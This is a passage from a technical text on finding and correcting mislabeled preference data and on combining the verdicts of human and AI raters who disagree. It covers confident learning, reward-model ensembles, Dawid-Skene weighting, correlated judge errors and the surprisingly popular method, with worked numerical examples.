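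A search that finds nothing is weak evidence either way. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study often took an empty search as support for the AI's answer, and a suspicious reviewer could take one as proof that the answer is wrong. It would help to write down, before searching, what evidence would justify changing the output. Similarly, if a code repair fails a test, someone should check that the task required the behavior being tested.

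### Flagging suspect labels automatically

A developer with 100,000 preference pairs cannot check them all by hand. Statistical methods pick out suspect labels by training a model on the data and finding labels the model would not have predicted.

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes one widely used version. The developer splits the data and trains a model on one part to predict the labels of another, so that the model never predicts a label it was trained on. For each class, the developer then sets a threshold equal to the average probability that the model gives that class on the items labelled with it. The method flags an item as probably mislabelled if the model's probability for a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold.

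Suppose reviewers label outputs "right" or "wrong", and the thresholds are 0.8 for right and 0.6 for wrong. The method flags an output labelled wrong if the model gives it an 85% chance of being right, but not if the model gives it a 70% chance. Separate thresholds stop the method from flagging too many outputs when a model is generally overconfident about one class.

Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true class. Under this assumption, a leopard photo is more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every leopard photo has the same chance of a wrong label. Reviewers' mistakes often depend on the particular item too. For example, workers rejected the BlackBerry figure far more often than an average correct figure.

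The flags also do not always match what people consider errors, as *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested related detectors, which track a model's predictions during training, against a list of errors that the annotators themselves had admitted. Of the 100 labels that the best detector ranked as most suspicious, about 24 were errors, whereas choosing at random would have found 15. GPT-4 found 46 and the other annotators' judgements found 47, but GPT-4 and the annotators had the advantage of seeing the written reasons.

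#### Several reward models

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for flipped labels in HH-RLHF by training ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they averaged how far the chosen answer's score was above the rejected one's. An average near zero means that the two answers scored about the same on average. In one such pair, a user asks for a running routine, and both answers just ask what kind the user wants. In about 25% of pairs the average was negative, so the rejected answer scored higher on average even though the models had trained on the opposite label.

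GPT-4's judgments mostly supported these scores. On held-out pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the human label in 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest average scores, 54% of those near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest. A reward model trained only on the lowest-scoring fifth of the training data did worse than guessing. It improved when Wang and colleagues reversed those labels and retrained it, so the pairs contained useful information but their labels were often backwards.

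Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, reversed labels on a larger scale. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained language models on the original and the altered labels, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each model's answers with the starting model's. Reversing the labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, the HH-RLHF gain is too large to be sampling error, but the TL;DR gain could easily be.

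#### Removing or reversing the flagged labels

Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in *Clean First, Align Later* and found that removing suspect pairs usually worked better than reversing their labels. In the best method, six public reward models voted on each pair, and a pair was suspect if most of them disagreed with its human label. The table shows how a separate reward model scored the answers of a language model trained on each version of the data. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

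| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the suspect pairs helped on all four datasets, while reversing their labels helped on only one and made results much worse on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 to find out why. Many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, so neither answer was much good and reversing the label fixed nothing. In other pairs the human label had been correct, and reversing it introduced an error.

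They also tested a method like Wang and colleagues', using eight reward models trained on the dataset itself. On HH-RLHF, reversing the suspect labels lowered the score from 6.00 to 5.25, although Xu and colleagues had found that reversal helped on the same dataset. The two teams used different language models and measures of success, so it is unclear which result would hold elsewhere. Removal is the safer default because a mistaken removal only loses a good label.

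#### When the careful rater looks wrong

In all these methods, a model trained on biased labels learns the bias and may then flag the raters who do not share it. In the previous section's example, raters choose a polished wrong answer over a plain right one 62% of the time, so the reward model learns the same preference. It will flag the other 38% of the labels on these pairs, which are the correct ones. If the developer reverses the flagged labels, every label on these pairs will be wrong.

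The overall error rate can fall at the same time. In that example, these pairs were a quarter of the total, and 31% of all labels were wrong. Reversing every label the reward model disagrees with would correct all the mistakes in the other three quarters, so only 25% of all labels would be wrong. The trained model might well improve on average, but the data would no longer contain any evidence against polished wrong answers. The gains Xu and colleagues measured therefore don't refute this objection.

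Their later experiments are even more exposed to this problem, because they used the altered labels as the ground truth for testing their main method, which asks people to relabel only the pairs that are difficult for a reward model. Relabeling 6% of HH-RLHF raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. But the labels supposedly supplied by people and the ground truth used to score the result had both already passed through a reward model. Such labels are probably easier for another reward model to predict than the original human labels.

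An outside judge can provide a partly independent check on the labels. GPT-4 had not been trained on the HH-RLHF raters' labels in the way the ten reward models had, and its judgments contradicted 84% of the lowest-scoring labels, so many of those labels are probably wrong. But GPT-4 may favor polished answers, as the raters did, which would make its agreement with the reward models weaker evidence. Public reward models have the same problem if their developers trained them on similar data.

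#### What the share of flagged labels means

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, the software for confident learning, to estimate how many labels are wrong in five datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These rates probably include more than raters' mistakes. If they were true error rates, almost half of SHP's labels would be wrong, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. For HH-RLHF, Pan and colleagues list 321,600 items, about twice the number of pairs in the dataset, which suggests that they treated each answer as a separate item labelled good or bad. If so, the losing answer in a pair is labelled "bad" even when both are good, and the software may flag that label although the rater's comparison was correct.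 The ten reward models, which compared the two answers directly, disagreed with only about 25% of the labels in the same dataset.

Bad labels can also produce a low flagged share, because the share measures how predictable the labels are. For example, an AI judge that always prefers longer answers makes consistent mistakes, and the software would flag few of them. It would therefore be risky to use the flagged share as the flip rate in a corrected training loss.

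A developer can measure how accurate the flags are by having reviewers determine the correct label for random samples of flagged and unflagged items, without seeing the original labels. Suppose a method flags 25% of the labels, and 60% of the flagged labels and 5% of the others turn out to be wrong. Then about 19% of all labels are wrong, and the method has found 80% of them. Reversing the flagged labels would lower the error rate only to about 14%, because the 40% of flagged labels that were correct would become wrong. Removing them would lower it to 5% but discard a quarter of the data. Reviewers should also record which answer in each pair was more polished, because the remaining errors could still be mostly of one kind, such as favoring the more polished answer.

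## Combining overseers who disagree

A developer with several verdicts on the same output must combine them into one decision or training label. The simplest way is a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers each reject 5% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones, and make their mistakes independently. The table shows the results of different voting rules.

| Rule | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs rejected |
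|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 5% | 60% |
| Reject if any of the three objects | 14% | 94% |
| Reject if at least two object | 0.7% | 65% |
| Reject only if all three object | 0.01% | 22% |

Only the majority vote improves both rates. When the model is right 95% of the time, the majority vote cuts the share of rejections that are false alarms from 61% to about 18%.

### When a majority beats one rater

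The French mathematician Condorcet described the conditions for this in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, larger groups are more accurate, and their accuracy approaches 100%. If every voter is right less than half the time, larger groups are less accurate. A majority of three voters, each right with probability *p*, is right with probability

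*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three raters vote independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right 90% of the time for *p* = 0.8 and 65% for *p* = 0.6, but only 32% for *p* = 0.38. The last figure is for the earlier raters who prefer polish, when they compare a plain right answer with a polished wrong one. Voting lowers their accuracy because it magnifies their shared bias.

Condorcet's condition has to hold for each kind of item, not just on average. Those raters chose the right answer in 69% of all pairs, but in 38% of the quarter of pairs in which only the wrong answer was polished. A majority of three would raise overall accuracy to about 74% but lower accuracy on that quarter to 32%, and a developer who looked only at the overall figure would miss the decline.

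The condition also applies separately to right and wrong outputs. Three reviewers who each catch 40% of errors catch only 35% by majority vote, even if each is right about most outputs.

### Raters who make the same mistakes

Independence is often the harder condition to meet. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI judges from seven model families decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer key for the 1,000 items was the most common label among 100 people. Kohli measured how much the judges' errors overlapped and converted this into a number of effective votes:

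effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation but does not directly give the accuracy of a vote, so Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases, compared with about 0.02% for the independent judges.

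The same thing happened with preference pairs. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the panel chose the better answer 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%. A developer would need an answer key to know which judge was best, so this does not mean picking a judge blindly is better than voting.

Using judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. These models are now old, and the correlation may be higher or lower for newer ones.

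Kohli estimates that ten people provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on such tasks, about twice as many as the AI panel. But the answer key was the majority view of human annotators, so any mistake most of them shared counted as correct, and the comparison cannot measure how often people make the same mistakes.

Adding many more AI judges does not solve the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on three tasks of this kind. The researchers also took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with models ranked 15th or lower. This made the panels more diverse and raised their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the replaced models had been making the same mistakes as the others. Finding these replacements required an answer key.

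#### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can make a similar mistake when combining an AI's opinion with their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this correlation neglect and cites laboratory experiments in which people treated overlapping reports as independent. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, November 2026) reports on later work by the same MIT-led team. One example is a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis.

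*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* models evidence as a set of equally informative clues. Suppose a reviewer has 15 clues and is right 80% of the time, and the AI has five of the same clues and no others. The AI's conclusion then adds no information, but a reviewer who treats it as independent evidence counts five clues twice, and accuracy drops to 78.6%. This is the largest drop the model allows for a reviewer who is right 80% of the time alone and gives the AI's evidence its full weight, so double counting by itself does limited damage.

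The researchers then analysed 2,199 answers from 315 workers, who answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response. They found that the workers did not completely neglect the overlap, which was only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's. The workers' bigger mistake was giving the AI only about 28% of the weight they should have. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they ended up following it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that followed it 92% of the time would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With the weaker Llama model, a rule built the same way lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, perhaps because the workers could read the AI's reasoning and the rule did not use it.

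Correlation neglect therefore explains little of what these workers did wrong. It better describes the mistake of a developer who sees nine AI judges agree and treats that as nine independent confirmations.

### Weighting raters by their error rates

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each rater's reliability from the votes alone. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies it to yes-or-no verdicts by AI judges.

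The method gives each rater a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each verdict for each true state of the output. In the notation used so far:

| | Rater approves | Rater objects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | 1 − *f* | *f* |
| **Output is wrong** | 1 − *d* | *d* |

The developer could calculate these rates by counting if it knew which outputs were right. With the rates, it could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each output is right. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

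The usual first guess for the probability that output *i* is right, *q*<sub>i</sub>, is the share of raters who approved it. The first step then estimates the overall share of right outputs, π, and each rater's error rates:

π = average of *q*<sub>i</sub> over all outputs

*f* = (sum of *q*<sub>i</sub> over outputs the rater objected to) / (sum of *q*<sub>i</sub> over all outputs the rater judged)

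*d* = the same fraction with 1 − *q*<sub>i</sub> in place of *q*<sub>i</sub>

The second step updates the probability for each output. Let *R* be the product of the probabilities of the raters' actual verdicts if the output is right, and *W* the same product if it is wrong. Then

*q*<sub>i</sub> = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*W*)

The developer repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. This is a form of expectation-maximisation. No round makes the observed votes less probable, but the procedure can settle on an answer that is not the best overall.

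#### One output, three raters

Suppose 90% of outputs are correct. Rater 1 approves 95% of correct outputs and catches 80% of wrong ones. Raters 2 and 3 each approve 70% of correct outputs and catch 60% of wrong ones. Rater 1 approves an output, and the other two object.

If the output is right, these verdicts have probability 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0855. If it is wrong, they have probability 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.072. The output is therefore right with probability

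(0.9 × 0.0855) / (0.9 × 0.0855 + 0.1 × 0.072) ≈ 91%

The two objections carry little weight because these raters object to so many correct outputs. Each objection halves the odds that the output is correct, while rater 1's approval multiplies them by 4.75. The odds start at 9 to 1 and end at about 10.7 to 1.

| Rater 1 | Raters 2 and 3 | Probability that the output is right |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Both object | 91% |
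| Objects | Both approve | 63% |
| Objects | One approves, one objects | 33% |
| Objects | Both object | 12% |

If the developer accepts every output that is more likely right than wrong, the method and the majority vote differ only in the first row. About 84 of every 1,000 outputs would get the verdicts in that row. A majority vote would reject all 84, of which 77 are right and 7 are wrong. If only half of all outputs were right, the first row's probability would fall to 54%, so the same votes would leave much more doubt about whether a weaker model's output was right.

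The probabilities also help decide which outputs to check again. Rechecking an output with a 63% chance of being right is usually more useful than rechecking one with a 91% chance.

In the next round of estimation, the output in the first row counts as 0.91 of a right output and 0.09 of a wrong one, so it adds 0.91 to the false alarms of raters 2 and 3 and 0.09 to their catches.

#### What the method assumes

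The method assumes that each output has one true state, and that a rater's chance of misjudging it depends only on that state. A rater who catches 80% of wrong outputs is therefore assumed to be as likely to catch a subtle error as an obvious one.

It also assumes that, once the true state is known, one rater's verdict gives no further information about another's. If rater 3 had copied rater 2, their objections should count as one, and the probability in the example would be 96% instead of 91%.

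Finally, the votes alone are not enough to determine which group of outputs is right, because swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" throughout, along with the raters' error rates, would fit the votes equally well. Starting the estimation from the vote shares usually settles this in favour of the majority. At least three raters are also needed, because two raters' yes-or-no votes produce only three independent frequencies, too few to estimate two error rates for each rater and the share of right outputs.

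Scales with more possible scores need more data. With five possible scores, each confusion matrix has 25 cells, and most will be nearly empty if there are few outputs. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tested this with five AI judges scoring news summaries. On 1,600 summaries, Dawid and Skene's method had a rank correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a plain average of the judges' scores. On samples of 50 summaries, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.529 and 0.526 respectively.

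Ahn's own method instead describes each judge with five numbers. One measures how strongly the judge's scores follow quality, and the other four set the judge's cutoffs between scores. The method scored 0.550 on the small samples. This problem is less serious for yes-or-no verdicts, which require only two error rates per rater.

### Difficult items and paired comparisons

GLAD, which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, allows items to differ in difficulty. It gives each rater an ability and each item an ease, and sets the chance of a correct verdict to

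σ(ability × ease)

where σ is the logistic function from the reward-model formula. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, but only 62% of the time on an item with an ease of 0.25. When good raters disagree, GLAD can conclude that the item is hard instead of lowering its estimate of their ability.

But GLAD has only one ability score per rater, so it cannot distinguish a strict rater from a lenient one, which a confusion matrix can do. Its measure of an item's ease is also never negative, so it treats the hardest possible item as one on which everybody guesses. It therefore cannot represent an item that generally competent raters usually get wrong, such as the BlackBerry emissions figure, on which workers did much worse than chance. GLAD would probably infer that the majority's verdict on such an item was correct.

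Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, applies the idea to preference pairs. It combines the Bradley-Terry formula with a reliability η for each rater:

P(rater prefers A to B) = η σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) + (1 − η) σ(*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>)

A rater with η = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry formula, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η near 0 usually picks the worse answer. This is the corrected training loss described earlier, with a separate flip rate of 1 − η for each rater instead of one shared rate.

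Raters' labels can differ greatly in weight. When one answer is clearly better, a label from a rater with η = 0.95 changes the odds by a factor of 19, while one from a rater with η = 0.6 changes them by a factor of only 1.5. Outweighing one rater with η = 0.95 takes eight independent raters with η = 0.6. But Crowd-BT gives each rater the same η for every pair, so it cannot represent someone who is reliable except when the wrong answer is polished.

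### When most raters share the mistake

All these methods score raters partly on their agreement with one another, which can penalise the one rater who is right. Suppose four people check emissions figures. Three misunderstand the same reporting rule and give the wrong verdict on the 20% of figures it affects, but are right about the rest. The fourth is always right.

The three raters always agree, so Dawid and Skene's method will estimate that they are always right and that the fourth is wrong 20% of the time. Adding more figures will only make this estimate more certain. Gold items could correct it, because the developer can hold their true verdicts fixed during estimation, but only if some of them involve the misunderstood rule. Otherwise the developer needs another way to take the fourth rater's view into account, such as asking raters for written reasons or having them predict each other's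 votes to find a "surprisingly popular" answer.

In tests on AI judges, weighting has both raised and lowered accuracy. In Kohli's experiment, Dawid and Skene's method lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on the main dataset, raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on another, and made almost no difference on the other two, including the preference pairs. Weights based on the judges' known accuracy raised overall accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The judges made so many of the same mistakes that reweighting them could correct very few.

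In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects with 11 to 20 smaller models as judges. The CivilComments task is to decide whether a comment is toxic, and the other datasets contain preference pairs. The figures are the percentages of judgments that match the datasets' labels.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 56.4 |
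| CivilComments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 69.5 | 74.9 |
| PKU-Better | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.7 | 77.9 |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8 | 54.8 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 60.0 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 81.4 |

Dawid and Skene's method beat the majority vote by more than ten points on the summaries and lost to it by about 15 points on both PKU datasets. A developer without an answer key could not have predicted which would happen. Zhao and colleagues blame such failures on habits the judges share, such as a preference for long answers, although the table doesn't separate this from other causes. The labels are also imperfect, so some judgments counted as mistakes may have been correct.

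CARE-Tensor, one version of the paper's method, assumes that two hidden properties of an answer affect the judges' scores: its quality and a distraction such as its length. It sorts the judges into three groups whose remaining errors are roughly independent, and uses the pattern of agreement between the groups to estimate both properties. It beat the other three methods in the table on every dataset.

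CARE's weak point is its default assumption that quality causes the strongest variation shared by the judges. If most of them care more about polish than correctness, CARE could mistake polish for quality. Where this may happen, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items, but the ratings need to come from people who don't share the bias. Choosing the wrong version of CARE can also reduce accuracy. Another version, CARE-SVD, agreed with only 54.3% of the SHP labels, well below the majority vote.

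### Disagreement worth keeping

The methods so far treat disagreement as error. Researchers in a different tradition hold that some of it reflects real differences between people, which a single label would erase.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors on whether AI answers met particular criteria. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in the doctors' overall leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between the criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was random.

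Adjusting for how strict or lenient each doctor is would change little. Removing the votes of seven unusual doctors changed the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. But equally lenient doctors can differ in accuracy, so weighting their votes by accuracy might still help.

Some of the disagreement came from missing information. Doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where medicine itself had no settled answer and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

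Borgohain and Mariathas argue for keeping the full distribution of labels, so that a benchmark can distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of doctors. This is hard to do with their data, because 94% of the cases had only two graders. If 80% of all doctors would approve an answer, two randomly chosen doctors will still split 32% of the time, and in those cases the recorded distribution will be 50-50.

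No doctor in the dataset graded the same case twice, either, so the 81.8% may include a lot of inconsistency within individual doctors. The researchers cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormal cells agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. When doctors are this inconsistent, a disagreement between two of them is weak evidence that they hold different views.

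Disagreement also depends on how the developer asks the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, once by rating each answer separately and once by choosing between the two. Two students judged each pair. Only about a quarter of the pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. A student's preference was the same in both formats 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a separate choice.

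One round of votes is therefore not enough to show that an item is inherently controversial. But random slips would also produce disagreements that don't repeat, so the experiment does not prove that the format caused the difference.

#### Stable differences between people

Differences that persist across many items are better evidence of real points of view. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied the labels and written reasons of the four VariErr annotators. A program could identify the annotator from one label and its reason 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It was right 96% of the time when 50 of an annotator's responses were averaged.

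Some of those habits concern writing style, such as the length of an explanation or the use of quotations. The annotators also differed in how often they used each label, but the 96% does not measure how much their judgements differed. An annotator's judgements can be consistent and still be wrong. With only four annotators per dataset, the study can't show how many distinct points of view a larger group would have.

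#### Training on the disagreement

The simplest way to preserve disagreement among raters is to train on every rater's label instead of the majority's. If seven of ten raters prefer answer A to answer B, the standard Bradley-Terry loss for that pair is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(7/3), or about 0.85. If the developer replaces the ten labels with one majority label, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap grows.

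An average still describes two groups poorly when they want different things. If 70% of users want short answers and 30% want detailed ones, a single reward model will favour short answers for everyone. The alternative is to train a separate model for each rater or group. Chen and colleagues trained one for each annotator, first on that person's own responses and then on comparisons between those responses and another annotator's response to the same item. The training treated the other annotator's response as valid but less typical of the person. The resulting models imitated the annotators better than a language model given examples of their work, but the method requires hundreds of responses from each person.

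AI judges are a poor substitute for asking many people. Li and colleagues compared the spread of labels from their 32 AI judges with the spread among human annotators. The AI panel's error was about what you would expect from asking two to four randomly chosen people.

### Choosing between the two treatments

If an output has a right answer, the developer should try to find it. When raters disagree about a wrong dose, for example, training on both verdicts would teach a model that the dose is a matter of opinion. Weighting raters makes sense if some are more reliable than others and their mistakes are mostly independent. Gold items, whose correct answers are already known, can test both conditions if they include the kinds of cases that all the raters might get wrong. Without gold items, a majority vote is a reasonable default, but near-unanimous agreement among similar AI judges should not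 count as proof.

If no fact or expert consensus settles the matter, the developer should remove careless errors, supply any missing context, and keep the remaining individual labels. Separate models are worth the expense only if the same differences between people recur across many items and the product can serve each group differently. A company that must give everyone the same answer still has to choose one, but it can record how many people would object.

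Many outputs need both a factual check and a record of differing preferences. Suppose six doctors approve an AI's reply to a patient and four reject it, two because they think the dose is too high and two because they find the tone too blunt. If only the six-to-four vote is recorded, these two objections can't be told apart. Someone should look up the dose, and if it is wrong, the reply is wrong despite the majority. The views on tone can stay in the data as a preference that only some doctors hold.

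## When a dissenting overseer should prevail

When one overseer objects to an output that others accept, somebody has to decide whether to keep it, change it or investigate further. The dissenter may disagree with other reviewers or with the model. A dispute with the model is harder to settle because the model's own confidence is part of the evidence about who is right.

### One overseer against the others

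Take the preceding section's three raters again, with a model that is right 90% of the time. Raters 2 and 3 each approve 70% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones. If both approve an output, the odds that it is right are

9 × (0.70/0.40)² ≈ 27.6 to 1

or about 96%. Rater 1 objects to 80% of wrong outputs but only 5% of right ones, so an objection from rater 1 divides the odds by 16, to about 1.7 to 1, or 63%.

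The output is still more likely right than wrong, so changing it automatically would usually be a mistake, but it is worth checking. Rater 1 alone objects to about 35 of every 1,000 outputs, and 13 of those 35 are wrong. That is roughly one error for every three outputs checked, compared with one in 29 for random outputs that raters 2 and 3 approved.

A lone objection from rater 2 is much weaker evidence of an error, since the output still has a 97% chance of being right if raters 1 and 3 approve it.

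A dissenter who is reliable enough should prevail. If rater 1 rejected fewer than 2.9% of right outputs and still caught 80% of wrong ones, an output that only rater 1 rejected would be more likely wrong than right. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves a general rule for raters who make independent mistakes. If two answers are equally likely beforehand, one rater should overrule the rest when that rater's odds of being right exceed the product of the others' odds. A rater who is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, enough to overrule two raters who are each right 80% of the time (4 × 4 = 16), but not three (4 × 4 × 4 = 64).

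These calculations need error rates measured on similar items, and they fail when the majority shares a mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. So on about 14% of the questions, the majority was wrong and at least one dissenter was right. Some of those dissenters were probably lucky. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so counting votes would not have shown which dissenter to believe.

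#### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find a correct minority without an answer key or any record of past accuracy. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method picks the answer that receives more votes than people predicted.

One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city in that state. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and they also expect to be outnumbered. In the version given in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), 60% of people vote yes and predict that 90% will do so, while 40% vote no and predict that 60% will vote yes. The average prediction for yes is

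0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%

Only 60% actually vote yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is correct.

Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, because people on both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also show that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always work, even if everyone reasons perfectly, because two questions can have identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers.

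| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two questions. In this model, people know what share would vote yes if the answer were yes and what share would if it were no, but they don't know which is true, so their predictions fall between the two. An answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, so the right answer's actual share exceeds the average prediction.

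The method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions, including 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. It also helped in judging the prices of artworks. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority vote was right only 10% of the time. The method accepted a price above $30,000 when about a quarter of the votes supported it.

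#### When the method fails

The method depends on the informed minority knowing that it is a minority. For example, only 21% of workers correctly accepted the BlackBerry emissions figure. Nobody asked them to predict how many others would accept it, so the predictions here are invented. If the 79% who rejected the figure expected 10% of people to accept it, and the 21% who accepted it expected 40%, the average prediction would be 16%. The actual 21% is higher, so the method would choose the right verdict. If those who accepted it had expected 70% instead, the average would be 23%, and the method would choose the wrong one.

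People must also predict how often others make careless mistakes. If 8% of workers press the wrong button and everyone expects only 3% to do so, the wrong verdict becomes surprisingly popular.

Small panels are another problem. In a panel of three, one objection is 33% of the votes. If the objector expects half of reviewers to object and the other two expect 10%, the average prediction is 23%. The actual share is higher, so the method selects the objector's answer. When most outputs are right, it could select nearly every lone objector's answer. Prelec and colleagues prove their result for very large groups, and in their simulations the method worked well but imperfectly for small ones.

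Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, point out that the guarantee covers only questions with two possible answers and a narrow range of ways information might be spread among people. Their method uses probabilities instead of votes, and did better in an experiment on the prices of digital artworks. It also requires most people's information to be roughly independent, and reviewers who all learned from the same faulty guidelines would not meet that requirement.

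*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports mixed results from using the method to predict future events.

| Who made the predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Football: all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football: best scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| US elections: all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
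| US elections: self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| US elections: best scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball: mostly well-informed fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

All these differences are small enough to be due to chance. But the method did slightly better than the majority whenever the participants had shown real knowledge, which fits the theory. Future events are also a hard test because nobody yet knows the answer.

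Ai and colleagues find that the method does no better than a majority vote among language models. They argue that models have less of the shared bias that the method corrects in people. The Colombian law results cast doubt on that explanation, since those models mostly made the same mistakes. The method may also have failed to beat the vote because Ai and colleagues did not ask the models for predictions. They calculated each prediction from how often the models agreed across all questions, which cannot show that a particular question misleads most models.

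The method is therefore most useful for large groups in which a few people have specialist knowledge. Even then, a developer can use a surprisingly popular objection as a reason to check the facts, without letting it decide the matter.

### A person against the model

When a person and a model disagree, the simplest form of routing uses the model's verdict if the model is confident and the person's otherwise. Jain and colleagues tested this with their AI fact-checker. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence by the share of usable runs that reached the most common verdict. If that share was 62% or less, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority verdict of unassisted people.

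The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the human majority on 80.6%. Routing only 280 sentences to people raised accuracy to 89.3%. People were right on 71.3% of those sentences and the AI on 60.5%, so the net gain was about 30 correct verdicts.

The published figures also show what would have happened on the other 1,638 sentences:

AI: (0.877 × 1,918 − 0.605 × 280) / 1,638 ≈ 92%

People: (0.806 × 1,918 − 0.713 × 280) / 1,638 ≈ 82%

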